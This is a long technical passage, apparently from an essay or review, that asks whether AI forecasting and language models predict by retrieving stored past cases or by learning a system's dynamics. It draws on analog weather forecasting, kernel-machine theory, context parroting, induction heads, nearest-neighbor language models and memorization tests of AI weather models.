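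Text has no obvious measure of distance, but training supplies one. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, notes that attention has the form of a kernel smoother but measures similarity between learned representations rather than raw inputs. Much of what a model has learned may therefore lie in its measure of similarity, and calling attention an average doesn't explain that part. Shalizi thinks that identifying attention with kernel smoothing doesn't diminish the engineering achievement, since researchers worked on kernel methods for years without getting comparable results.

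### Recovering the dynamics from analogs

Forecasters can also improve a forecast by changing how they use the same analogs. *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems* (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2020) compares three methods: averaging the analogs' outcomes, adding their average change to the present state, and fitting a line that relates the analogs to their outcomes.

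A chaotic system with one variable shows the difference. Each value x is followed by 4x(1 − x), a rule the forecaster doesn't know. The present value is 0.300, so the next will be 0.840. The archive holds two analogs, 0.320 and 0.340, which led to 0.8704 and 0.8976.

| Method | Forecast | Error | Change in forecast if the start is 0.001 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the outcomes | 0.884 | 0.044 | 0 |
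| Add the average change | 0.854 | 0.014 | 0.0010 |
| Fit a line | 0.843 | 0.003 | 0.0014 |
| True rule | 0.840 | 0 | 0.0016 |

The slope of the fitted line estimates how strongly the next value depends on the present one. With many variables, each pair of present and later variables has its own slope, and together these slopes estimate the Jacobian matrix of the flow map. Platzer and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the error of plain averaging is proportional to the distance between the present state and the average of the analogs. Fitting a line removes this error and leaves one that shrinks with the square of the distance. If both analogs in the example were half as far away, the error of averaging would fall by about half and the error of the line by about three-quarters.

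Averaging the outcomes is the same as fitting a line with a slope of zero, and adding the average change is the same as fixing the slope at one. Tippett and DelSole showed in 2013 that the constructed analogs the Climate Prediction Center uses for sea-surface temperature are also equivalent to a linear regression, one that weights all cases equally. One could correctly call the method retrieval, because it combines past cases, or a simple dynamical model, because it fits a rule.

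However, the rule estimated from analogs is only local, and it may be incomplete. Platzer and colleagues tested the regression on a three-variable chaotic system that Lorenz published in 1963. With 40 analogs per forecast, the estimated rates became more accurate as the archive grew. But the system's attractor is nearly flat, with a dimension of about 2.06, so neighboring states lie almost in a plane. The regression estimated the rates within that plane much more accurately than it estimated the full Jacobian, because the archive has almost no examples of states displaced from the plane. With the system's equations, one can calculate the effect of a displacement in any direction.

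Regression also needs at least as many analogs as variables. In one test with an eight-variable version of Lorenz-96 and only nine analogs, the typical error in the estimated rates was 2.66. Assuming that each variable depends only on itself and the two variables on either side reduced the error to 0.095. This helped far more than a slightly longer archive would have. A network that processes neighboring places together has a similar advantage built in.

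*Operator-Theoretic Framework for Forecasting Nonlinear Time Series with Kernel Analog Techniques* (Alexander and Giannakis, 2019) proves that, under standard assumptions, a kernel analog forecast approaches the conditional expectation as the archive grows without limit. The conditional expectation is the average outcome over all states that fit what the forecaster has observed, and no other forecast from the same observations has a smaller mean squared error. *Kernel-based Prediction of Non-Markovian Time Series* (2020) gives a similar result for a version based on kernel smoothing.

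If the forecaster observes the complete state of a deterministic system, only one outcome is possible, so the conditional expectation is the flow map. Training a network to minimize squared error moves it toward the same function. With unlimited data, the analog forecaster and an ideally trained network would therefore agree on every state of the attractor. In practice they can differ because the record is finite and they estimate the outcomes of unrecorded states differently.

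Some researchers have deliberately combined the two. Chattopadhyay, Nabizadeh and Hassanzadeh (2020), in *Analog forecasting of extreme-causing weather patterns using deep learning*, trained a neural network to sort maps of the 500-millibar surface by features it learned from the data. It used the category to predict whether a heat wave or cold spell would begin in North America one to five days later, and in which region. They presented this as analog forecasting, although the trained network does not search an archive.

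### Domingos's theorem

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a much broader claim in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). He argues that deep networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights step by step, are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares each new case with it.

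The argument starts from the fact that each adjustment is a sum of contributions, one from every training example. An example's contribution changes the output for a new input x only if the two depend on the weights in related ways. The tangent kernel Kₜ(x, xᵢ) measures this relation at time t in training. It is the dot product of two gradients, which are lists of how much the output for each input would change if one nudged each weight. Adding up all the adjustments gives

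f(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ Lᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the untrained network and Lᵢ′(t) is the rate at which the error on example i changes with the output. Domingos then rearranges this into

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b,

which has the form of a kernel machine, a method that stores training examples and adds up their weighted similarities to a new input. K is now the tangent kernel accumulated over the whole of training. On this view, it is unsurprising that networks often get worse as inputs move away from the nearest training example.

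The usual objection is that the weights aᵢ and the term b depend on x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof. In an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed once training ends, as are the entries of a lookup table. If the weights could vary freely with x, we could write almost any function in this form by setting each aᵢ to f(x) divided by the number of examples and by K(x, xᵢ). The general form therefore barely constrains the function, and any real content must come from how training determines the weights and the kernel.

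Several replies develop this objection. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, note that Domingos's construction can be "much more complex than a typical kernel machine." They prove a proper equivalence for infinitely wide networks, whose tangent kernel stays constant during training. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, prefer to stop before the rearrangement, so that the weights don't depend on x. The kernel still changes during training, however, so only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

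Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that Domingos's result describes an ensemble of kernel machines and assumes infinitely small training steps. But they also derive an exact version, with fixed weights and ordinary steps, for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes low probabilities for the correct answer. Next-token training uses the same loss, so the dependence on x may be a weak defense for language models in particular, although Bell and colleagues tested much smaller classifiers.

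A better reason to resist the lookup reading is that even a true kernel machine can apply a general rule. For instance, a model might multiply its input by a single weight w. The weight starts at 0, and training on one example, with input 1 and output 2, moves it to 2. The tangent kernel is the product of the two inputs being compared, so the similarity between a new input x and the stored input 1 is x. In Domingos's form, the prediction is 2 times this similarity, so for an input of 1,000 the model predicts 2,000. We can describe this as a comparison with one memorized example or as the rule "double the input", and the rule works however far the input is from the example.

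Ordinary kernel regression can also find a general solution before it memorizes. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies tasks in which a model must work out the answer from examples in its context. With a moderate amount of training data, kernel regression approximates the general solution. With more data, it adds the finer detail that leads to the memorizing solution.

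*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's result to the training procedures used in practice, and describes prediction as "kernel-weighted retrieval" from stored features. This is retrieval in a much weaker sense than looking up a similar day, because inputs count as similar when their gradients are similar, even if the inputs themselves look very different. Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a sine wave, which count as close however far apart they are.

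Courtois and colleagues found that networks extrapolated perfectly on simple problems but failed on unfamiliar inputs when judging whether parts of a drawn shape were connected. The theorem applies in both cases, so knowing that a network has this form isn't enough to predict whether it will extrapolate.

### Five observable differences

The claim that a model predicts by retrieval is testable only if some methods of prediction don't count as retrieval. If all interpolation counted, even doubling a number would be retrieval. Here, pure retrieval means comparing the present case with stored cases by a fixed measure of surface similarity, then copying or averaging what followed the closest ones. A pure dynamical model applies a rule that is equally accurate whether or not the training data contained similar states.

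Retrieval and a dynamical model can agree for a long time, as an example from Shalizi's notes shows. A machine prints 0s and 1s at random, except that the 1s always come in runs of even length. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, one needs to remember only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. After an odd number, another 1 must follow. A lookup table can make the same predictions, but it needs a separate entry for each length. If the longest run in the record is 20, the table and the rule agree until a run reaches a twenty-first 1. Shalizi expects language models to handle such sequences with more and more special cases, because they have no memory beyond their context. Within that context, though, a network could in principle learn to count.

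Researchers can look for the following differences in weather and text.

| Observation | Pure retrieval | Pure dynamical model | What blurs the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with an explicit retrieval method that has the same data | No better than the best such method | Better, especially where close matches are rare | A network may retrieve with a better measure of similarity |
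| Closeness of outputs to particular training examples | Copies, or blends of a few identifiable cases | No closer than real new cases are | A blend of many cases may resemble none of them |
| Accuracy when training leaves out similar cases | Falls as the nearest remaining case gets more distant | Unchanged | Fitted slopes reach a little beyond the record, and partial matches may remain |
| Accuracy when surface features change but structure doesn't | Falls | Unchanged | A learned measure of similarity may ignore the surface |
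| Prediction backward in time, and from slightly altered starts | Backward as easy as forward; small changes have no effect or cause a jump | Backward errors grow quickly if there is friction; forward, small differences grow at the system's own rate | Regression on analogs also makes small differences grow |

Comparing a network with an explicit analog method distinguishes only the extremes of pure retrieval and a dynamical model. A network that beats copying isn't merely copying, but it could still be averaging past cases in a cleverer way. A tie is equally ambiguous, because a good analog method with a long record of a simple system approaches the true flow map.

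Similarity to training examples also distinguishes retrieval from a dynamical model only in extreme cases. A long verbatim passage is strong evidence of recall. But a constructed analog can look unlike any of the past cases it combines, and a correct forecast of ordinary winter weather will resemble many past winter days however the forecaster made it.

Changing a puzzle's surface details, such as its names, has the same limitation. If accuracy collapses, the predictor depended on the names, but it may still have the right rule and fail because it misreads the unfamiliar wording. If accuracy holds up, the predictor may have applied a rule or found a stored puzzle with the same structure.

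Leaving out similar cases can reveal more, because researchers can vary how many they leave out and see how quickly accuracy falls. The result depends on what they count as similar. If they remove the strongest storms from one ocean but keep those in another, a forecaster who matches local patterns could still find good analogs. Removing the strongest storms from every ocean makes the test harder for retrieval, but a slope fitted to the remaining cases may still predict storms somewhat stronger than any of them.

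Time reversal is ambiguous in the earlier system whose next value is 4x(1 − x), because a present value of 0.84 could have come from 0.30 or 0.70. An archive search returns the past of whichever case matches best, while the rule alone doesn't determine which past occurred. In a system with friction, different pasts also lead to nearly the same present, so a small error in the present becomes a large one when the equations run backward. However, a network trained to predict backward may have learned a new statistical rule for the past. Successful backward prediction therefore distinguishes fitted predictors from physical equations run in reverse, but it can't always distinguish retrieval from a learned rule.

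For a finer comparison, at least in systems whose equations are known, researchers can change the starting state slightly and check whether a trained network's forecast changes by the correct amount. In the one-variable example, the true rule turned a change of 0.001 into 0.0016, the fitted line turned it into 0.0014, and averaging the same two outcomes left the forecast unchanged. A network that matches the correct change across many states must have captured how the system responds locally, even if it learned those responses by combining past cases.

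## Explicit retrieval methods compared with trained networks

A network that only retrieves should do no better than a good retrieval method with the same data. Researchers have compared the two on time series, text and, less completely, the atmosphere. Time series forecasting resembles weather forecasting because the data are measurements, and it resembles language modeling because many of the networks are transformers.

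### Copying from the context

General-purpose forecasting networks learn from hundreds of billions of data points across many fields. Given part of a new series as context, they forecast how it continues without further training. Amazon's Chronos, one of these networks, often forecasts chaotic systems by finding an earlier stretch of the context that resembles the latest one and repeating what came after it. In *Context Parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) turned this strategy into an explicit method and tested it against the networks.

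Context parroting is analog forecasting with the context as its archive. It has four steps:

1. Take the last few values of the context, for example the last five, as the pattern to match.
2. Slide a window of the same length through the earlier part of the context, leaving out windows that overlap the pattern, and calculate the distance between each window and the pattern.
3. Choose the window with the smallest distance.
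4. Copy everything that followed this window, up to the end of the context. If the forecast needs to be longer, copy the same stretch again.

Suppose the context is 3, 6, 9, 5, 2, 1, 3.1, 6.2 and the pattern has two values. The latest pattern is (3.1, 6.2), and the closest earlier window is (3, 6), at a distance of about 0.22. The forecast is 9, 5, 2, 1, 3.1, 6.2, and these six values then repeat. The method has no trained weights or equations, and its forecasts always end up repeating.

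Zhang and Gilpin tested it on 135 chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics, each with three to six variables. They recorded each system at 30 points per Lyapunov time. In the main test, every method received 512 points, or about 17 Lyapunov times, and forecast the next 300, or 10 Lyapunov times. It forecast each variable without information about the others. They repeated the test from 20 random starting points per system.

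Copying had a smaller average error than all six networks in the main comparison, including DynaMix, which was trained specifically on chaotic systems. Copying also came closest to the true long-run distribution of states, with about a millionth of the computation that Chronos needs. The next table shows how long five methods' forecasts stayed accurate, in Lyapunov times, when the systems were recorded at different intervals.

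| Points per Lyapunov time | Copying | Chronos | TimesFM | Time-MoE | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.70 | 3.93 | 1.92 | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| 30 | 2.15 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

With fewer points per Lyapunov time, a context of the same length reaches further into the past and offers more candidates to copy.

Several of the networks' forecasts soon flattened out toward the average. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this partly to training on squared error, which favors forecasting the average when the outcome is uncertain. Chronos instead sorts values into bins and predicts the next bin as a language model predicts the next token, which preserves the fluctuations. But the training method doesn't fully explain the other networks' poor results, because they did worse than copying even one Lyapunov time ahead, when much is still predictable,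 and even when scored by squared error.

Zhang and Gilpin conclude that a network that can't beat copying has arguably failed to learn the physics of the system. That seems right, but such a network doesn't necessarily copy. It could lose to copying because it copies badly, models the system badly or hedges. The evidence that Chronos copies is that its forecasts visibly repeat parts of the context.

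Chronos does more than copy, since it beat copying when the context was short. A short context often contains no good match, and Chronos can then continue the local trend. Copying had the smallest absolute error on heart recordings and on signals from 28 coupled electronic circuits. However, two of the networks, Moirai and Time-MoE, had slightly smaller errors than copying over 50 steps of a simulated turbulent flow.

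### Why copying did so well

These systems suit retrieval because their attractors have few dimensions. For an attractor of dimension 2, the simple recurrence formula gives a distance of about 0.04 of the attractor's size between the current state and the best of 512 matches. An error that large takes about two Lyapunov times to grow to a third of the attractor's size, which is close to the 2.15 Lyapunov times in the table.

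The formula also predicts how quickly copying should improve with more context, with slower gains in attractors of higher dimension. Zhang and Gilpin measured this rate for each system and compared it with the rate calculated from the attractor's dimension. The rank correlation was about 0.85, where 1 would mean that both rates ranked the systems identically. The length of the record therefore limits copying in practice much as the theory predicts.

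In 20 dimensions, halving the error would take about a million times as much context, so the success of copying on small chaotic systems is weak evidence of how well it would work on the global atmosphere.

AI weather models also receive less context than general-purpose networks, which have to learn about an unfamiliar system from their input. A weather model is trained on decades of records from a single system, but its input is only the present state or a few recent ones. It has no long context to copy from, so whatever it uses to forecast, whether stored cases or a rule, must be in its weights.

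### Induction heads

Language models contain a circuit, called an induction head, that works much like context parroting. It is the two-layer lookup described earlier, which finds a previous "Mount" in the context and retrieves the "Everest" that followed it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary attention heads learn this mechanism during standard training.

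*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identifies induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head that makes the right token more probable can't be recalling the sequence from training, because a long random sequence has almost certainly never occurred before. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that induction heads don't depend on memorized counts of word pairs.

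An induction head literally retrieves from the context but, like attention in general, it doesn't search the training text. Training has produced a circuit that implements Maxwell's principle as a general rule that what followed a token before will follow it again. The model can apply this rule to material it has never seen.

We know less about how much induction heads contribute to large models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), disabling them in small attention-only models damages their ability to learn from context. The heads also appear abruptly during training, just as that ability improves sharply. In larger models the mechanism is more complicated, although matching repeated sequences remains part of it.

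Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads together could match longer patterns and so produce context parroting. This might explain why language models trained only on text can forecast series of numbers. The conjecture is plausible, but they didn't trace such a circuit in Chronos.

### Counting transitions instead of copying

Copying uses only the best match. A network could use more of its context by combining what followed each similar state. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) argue that even very small transformers learn to do this.

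In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on a single variable of one chaotic system. They sorted the variable's values into 100 bins, treated each bin as a token, and trained the network to predict the next token. They then gave it up to 512 tokens from a different system and had it forecast that system without retraining. Across 100 pairs of systems, its forecasts of the unfamiliar system were better than simple baselines such as always predicting the average.

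Bao and colleagues describe the network's strategy in two parts. The network first reconstructs variables that it can't observe, as Takens's theorem allows. For example, determining which way a pendulum is moving requires two successive positions. A system with more dimensions requires more successive values.

To test this, they gave the networks one variable from versions of Lorenz-96 with 3 to 25 variables. For each version, they compared the network's forecasts with those of simple tables that predict the next value from the last k values, and found the k that gave the closest match. The best k rose in proportion to the system's dimension. Since the networks received only one variable, they must have picked up the dimension from patterns in the context.

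The network then estimates a transfer operator, a rule that moves a distribution of states forward in time. In an invented example with only three bins, the context is low, middle, high, low, middle, high, high, low, middle, low, middle, high. Counting the transitions gives the following table.

| From | To low | To middle | To high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| High | 2 | 0 | 1 |

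The present state is high. Two of the three recorded transitions from high went to low, so the forecast for the next step is low with probability 2/3 and high with probability 1/3. Applying the table again to both possibilities gives the forecast for the step after that, which is middle with probability 2/3, low with 2/9 and high with 1/9. In the real case, each row stands for a run of successive values rather than a single bin.

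Bao and colleagues extracted such a table from the network's forecasts and compared it with one calculated from all of the system's variables. The two agreed closely on the leading eigenvalues, the numbers that determine how slowly the system loses the memory of where it started. The network's errors also shrank as counting errors should. If a state has M possible successors and has occurred N times in the context, the expected error of its row is about

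(M − 1) / (2N),

where the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Doubling the context roughly doubles N and halves the error, and the measured errors followed this trend.

This is good evidence that the network behaves like a counter, and earlier theoretical work shows that a two-layer transformer can implement such a count. A pure counter would forecast the new system equally well whatever system it had trained on, but across 500 pairs of training and new systems, the network's error tended to rise with the statistical difference between the two (rank correlation 0.72). Its weights evidently still encoded some patterns from the training system.

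### Is a table of counts a model?

A transfer operator estimated by counting has features of both retrieval and a dynamical model. Each of its entries is a count of past events. If the system enters a state that isn't in the context, the row for that state is empty and the prediction can only be a default guess. The operator is therefore not a dynamical model by the definition used here, which also requires a model to apply to states that have never occurred.

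Yet the table can do things that copying can't, because it recombines single steps from the past instead of repeating a whole stretch. The sequence middle, low, middle, low never occurs in the example, but the table gives a system that starts in the middle a probability of 1/16 of following it. Applying the table repeatedly also gives how often each state will occur in the long run.

The operator is probably best described as a dynamical model with retrieved entries. It computes the next distribution from the present one, as a model should, but it has a rule only for states that the record covers. It is therefore useful to test how well a predictor fills the empty rows. For example, researchers could provide a context that covers only one half of an attractor and check the forecast when the system crosses into the other half. A predictor that had inferred the equations could continue forecasting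 there, but one that only counted transitions would have no examples to use.

Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing whether networks can infer hidden parameters or predict regimes that the context doesn't show, because copying can score well on the usual measures of both short-term and long-term accuracy.

The operator is distinct from the procedure that builds it. The network learned the procedure in training and could then apply it to a system it had never encountered, using counts from the context. Describing the network as retrieving its training data would therefore miss most of what it does.

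### Nearest neighbors for text

Some retrieval methods for text search the training data itself. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added one to an existing transformer. They ran the transformer once over its training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, and stored a vector for the context at every position, along with the word that came next. To predict a new word, their system finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current context's vector, gives closer ones more weight, and adds up the weights for each possible next word. This is the weighted forecast from the January example, applied to text. The system then mixes the result with the transformer's own prediction. In the Wikipedia test, the best mix gave the retrieval-based prediction a quarter of the weight.

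Perplexity is the usual score for such models, and lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Adding the neighbors reduced the transformer's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Adding a cache of recent words from the same document reduced it further to 15.79, a record at the time.

The system searched the same text that the transformer had trained on. If the transformer had already retrieved perfectly from that text, searching it again would have added nothing. The retrieved neighbors helped most with rare patterns such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences, which suggests that the weights had stored these incompletely.

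Another experiment was even more favorable to retrieval, which lowered perplexity more than training on the same text did. A transformer trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59, and training the same design on about 3 billion tokens reduced this to 15.17. When the transformer trained on 100 million tokens searched the 3 billion tokens instead of training on them, its perplexity fell to 13.73.

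However, this retrieval depended on what the transformer had learned. When Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the neighbors with an ordinary n-gram model, perplexity improved by only about 0.2. The difference came from how similarity was measured. "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" share little wording, but the same words can follow both, and the transformer gives them similar vectors. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that learning which contexts are alike is easier than predicting the next word.

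Adding neighbors helped larger networks less. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that neighbors cut the perplexity of GPT-2's smallest version, with 117 million weights, by 15 percent, from 14.84 to 12.55. They cut the perplexity of a version with 774 million weights by 8 percent, from 10.56 to 9.76. We can't tell from this trend whether the larger network had memorized more or generalized better, since either would leave less for the neighbors to add.

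### The longest match in a trillion tokens

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, tested a more literal kind of retrieval. Their method looks for the longest run of words at the end of the current text that also occurs in the archive, and predicts whatever followed it there. They indexed 5 trillion tokens but measured accuracy with an archive of 360 billion, from which they had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text.

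The method gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for an n-gram model limited to runs of five tokens. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, the method's figure rose above 75 percent.

In half of all cases, though, the longest match covered no more than about six tokens. If each token had ten plausible continuations, as in the earlier rough estimate, an archive of this size would cover runs of 11 or 12 tokens. Real text is therefore less repetitive than the estimate assumed, which makes literal retrieval harder.

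The method was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names that had already begun, but poor at predicting facts, such as which name should come next. Its strengths also differed from those of neural language models, and even a large network had not learned everything that a literal search could find. When Liu and colleagues mixed the method's predictions with those of Llama-2, a model with 70 billion weights, perplexity on the test text fell from 4.65 to 4.20, and a larger archive reduced it to 3.95.

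But early experiments indicated that the mixture might be worse than the network alone at writing text. The search sometimes proposed a completely irrelevant word, and the text then went off course. Predicting the next token of someone else's text is easier, because each prediction starts from correct text. When a system continues from its own output, one odd choice changes every later search. A method that is right about half the time can therefore perform much closer to a language model in a next-token test than when writing a whole page.

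### How much do word counts explain?

Researchers can also measure how closely counts from the training text reproduce a network's predictions, rather than making retrieval compete with the network. Nguyen (2024) did this in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, with rules that use up to seven preceding tokens. For each token, a rule can require an exact match, ignore the token or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule looks up what followed exactly these words, another what followed "the dog", and a third what followed "the", any word, and "dog". With seven tokens there are 378 distinct rules.

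Nguyen compared transformers with hundreds of n-gram rules, choosing the best-fitting rule separately for each prediction after seeing what the network had predicted. The chosen rule had the same top prediction as the network in 79 percent of cases for a transformer trained on simple children's stories, and in 68 percent for one trained on Wikipedia. With hundreds of rules available, some will agree by luck, so these figures are weaker evidence for the n-gram comparison than they seem. A single fixed rule, which always uses the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the network on the children's stories only 56.7 percent of the time.

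Nguyen acknowledges this limit, calling the rules a description rather than an explanation. An explanation would have to say in advance which rule applies to which context, and most of the network's skill may lie in making that choice. Nguyen also doubts that word-level rules could account for how a network responds to a request such as writing a rhyming poem about mathematics.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) fitted one formula to the probabilities that a model gave to tens of thousands of words, rather than choosing a separate rule for each prediction. The formula combines a word's overall frequency, its frequency after the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the rest of the context. They fitted it separately for each of more than 1,400 saved stages of training, from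 models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, using sentences that weren't in the training data.

Early in training, the three quantities explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, depending on the model. This share fell as training continued, most for the largest models, but after the first steps it never dropped below half. The models first followed the frequencies of single words and then those of longer runs of words. The largest models did better on standard tests later in training, when the formula explained their log-probabilities less well.

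Any good predictor of text will largely agree with these quantities, because some words are more common than others and coherent sentences stay on topic. Even a person who understood every sentence perfectly would give a high probability to "of" after "because". A share of one half may seem high for a supposed reasoner, but it therefore doesn't show that a model works by counting. The part the formula can't explain is more informative, and that part grew as the models became more capable.

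In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) compared models' predictions with people's answers on 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". At least 100 people had supplied the next word for each sentence. The rank correlation between a model's predictions and counts of five-word runs fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Larger models also generally agreed better with people's answers. Those answers had a correlation of only about 0.18 with the counts, so even the larger models' predictions followed the counts much more closely than people's answers did.

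Michaelov and colleagues found that five-word runs became more important relative to single-word frequency in larger models, while Jacobs and Grobol found a weaker link to five-word runs. This may be because Michaelov and colleagues counted runs in large web collections, including the models' own training text, while Jacobs and Grobol counted them only in Wikipedia. But both studies found that simple statistics account for less of a model's behavior as the model grows.

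None of these measurements covers the strongest current models, which are far larger and have been further trained on checked problems. Their developers don't publish the training text, so outsiders can't count its n-grams. If the trend continues, short n-grams should explain even less of these models' predictions. This would count against the literal n-gram comparison, but not against retrieval with a learned measure of similarity, which worked best for Khandelwal and colleagues.

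### Where analogs still compete in weather and climate

Forecasters still use analogs for tasks in which only a few numbers have to match, such as correcting numerical forecasts. To build an analog ensemble, a forecaster takes today's numerical forecast for one place, finds earlier occasions when the same model predicted something similar, and uses the measurements from those occasions as a set of possible outcomes.

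Suppose a numerical model predicts a wind of 8 meters per second at a wind farm tomorrow. If the measured wind averaged 6.5 on the 20 past days with the most similar forecasts, the forecaster lowers the forecast to 6.5 and uses the spread of those 20 measurements to estimate the uncertainty. With three quantities to match and two years of daily forecasts, the simple formula puts the nearest match at about 0.11 of the full range, which is close enough to be useful. The model's equations have already handled the high-dimensional part of the problem, so the analogs only have to correct its typical errors at that site.

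Analogs also do comparatively well at long range. Two weeks or more ahead, the details of today's weather matter less, and forecasts depend more on slowly changing conditions such as ocean temperatures. Choosing which conditions have to match is difficult. In 2023, Rader and Barnes introduced a way for a neural network to learn this, and used it to predict sea-surface temperatures years to decades ahead.

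Landsberg, Barnes and Newman (2025), in *AI-Informed Model Analogs for Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Prediction*, adapted the method to forecasts from two weeks to two months ahead. The network learns a mask, a map that assigns a weight to every location on the globe. In training, it multiplies two past states by the mask, measures the difference between the results, and uses it to predict how much the states will later differ in the region of interest. Training adjusts the mask until states that are similar after masking also develop similarly. The forecast is then an ordinary analog forecast, which averages the outcomes of the closest matches or takes a majority vote among them.

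Landsberg and colleagues searched for analogs in climate model simulations because the observational record is too short. Their monthly archive covers 19 simulations of 251 years each, or nearly 4,800 years in total. They tested the forecasts on simulated and real weather.

In all three forecasting tasks, analogs chosen with the learned mask gave better forecasts than analogs chosen by matching the whole globe or only the target region. They also beat climatology, which always forecasts the seasonal norm, and persistence, which assumes present conditions will continue. For summer temperatures in Southern California three to four weeks ahead, the mask gave extra weight to the western United States and the North Pacific. Its forecasts sorted periods into cold, neutral and warm with only about 4 percent fewer errors than climatology, though the reduction was more than 9 percent for the quarter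 of cases in which the analogs agreed most.

The best forecast for Southern California averaged 1,500 analogs. No single past state was a good guide, but the average contained a faint signal. As in Khandelwal's nearest-neighbor method, a network had learned what to compare and an explicit search found the matches. The method is still retrieval, because every forecast comes from identifiable past cases, but the mask contains information about which parts of the climate system influence which others.

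These tests don't compare analogs with AI weather models, and they don't cover forecasts of one to ten days, for which those models are best known. At that range, the evidence against simple copying is indirect. AI weather models beat numerical models on many measures, and numerical models long ago replaced analogs for daily forecasts. The details of today's weather also matter much more over a few days than over a month, so an analog has to match far more of the atmosphere than 40 years of records allow. A fairer comparison would use a method that matches the weather in pieces, as described earlier, but with a learned measure of similarity. If an AI weather model clearly beat that method using the same 40 years of data, that would be stronger evidence that the model had learned more than a good way to look up similar past weather.

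## Tracing outputs back to training examples

Researchers can search the training data for the sources of a particular forecast or sentence, which comparisons of accuracy can't reveal. For weather, they measure distances between maps. For text, they look for exact matches or estimate how much each training document contributed.

### The nearest-neighbor ratio test

Any realistic weather map resembles some past map, so a small distance to the nearest training example doesn't prove copying. Researchers who study image generators address the same problem by dividing the distance to the nearest training example by the distance to the second nearest. This ratio is near 0 for a copy, which lies much closer to its original than to anything else, and nearer 1 for a new case, which is usually about equally far from its two nearest examples.

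In the opening example, the two nearest January days were 3.0 and 4.1 away from today's weather, a ratio of 0.73. A near-copy of 20 January of year 2, 0.5 away from it, would have a ratio of about 0.07, because every other archived day is at least 7 away from that date.

Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years. In several of them, values grew without limit or seasons disappeared. Aurora and SFNO, two of the most stable models, could turn random noise into realistic weather. Both might simply have been replaying stretches of the training record, so Lehmann and colleagues applied the ratio test to one-year runs of each.

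They compared each simulated state with training data from 1979 to 2019, using only the roughly 860 days that fell within ten calendar days of the simulated date. They counted a state as memorized if its ratio was 0.5 or lower. For both models, the ratio stayed close to 1 all year.

They also started five runs from different fields of random noise. If the model had memorized a single sequence, the runs would have converged on it, but they remained distinct. Near the surface, they differed from each other about as much as states in the training data do, and higher up they differed about a third as much. Each run could still have replayed a different memorized sequence, so the ratio test is the more important check.

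### January weather labeled as June

Another experiment in the same study fits the retrieval explanation better. Many AI weather models take the date as input along with the weather. Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and another model, AIFS, the real weather of 1 January 2021 but labeled it 1 June. Within days, both models' forecasts drifted to June conditions.

In a physical model, the date matters mainly because it determines the sunlight. June sunlight would warm January air in the Northern Hemisphere too, but cold ground, snow and sea should make the warming take weeks or longer. The networks seem to have learned the typical conditions for each date and to pull the weather toward them. When the researchers held the date fixed, the simulated weather settled into a state without seasons. A small version of Aurora that they trained without dates also ran stably but had no seasonal cycle.

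When given January weather with a June label, a combination that never occurs in the training data, the models followed the label instead of the physics. This resembles a lookup in which the date is the key and the seasonal norm is the entry, but it doesn't show that the models look up how one day's weather turns into the next.

### What a ratio near 1 can hide

In high dimensions, nearly everything has a ratio near 1. Platzer and colleagues' formula for the distance to the k-th nearest analog implies a typical ratio of 2^(−1/D) in D dimensions, which is 0.79 in three dimensions and 0.97 in 20. For one set of wind fields, they estimated a dimension of about 13 and found that the nearest analogs were all at very similar distances. For 13 dimensions, the formula gives 0.95, so a real day that nobody had copied would have almost the same ratio as Aurora's simulated days.

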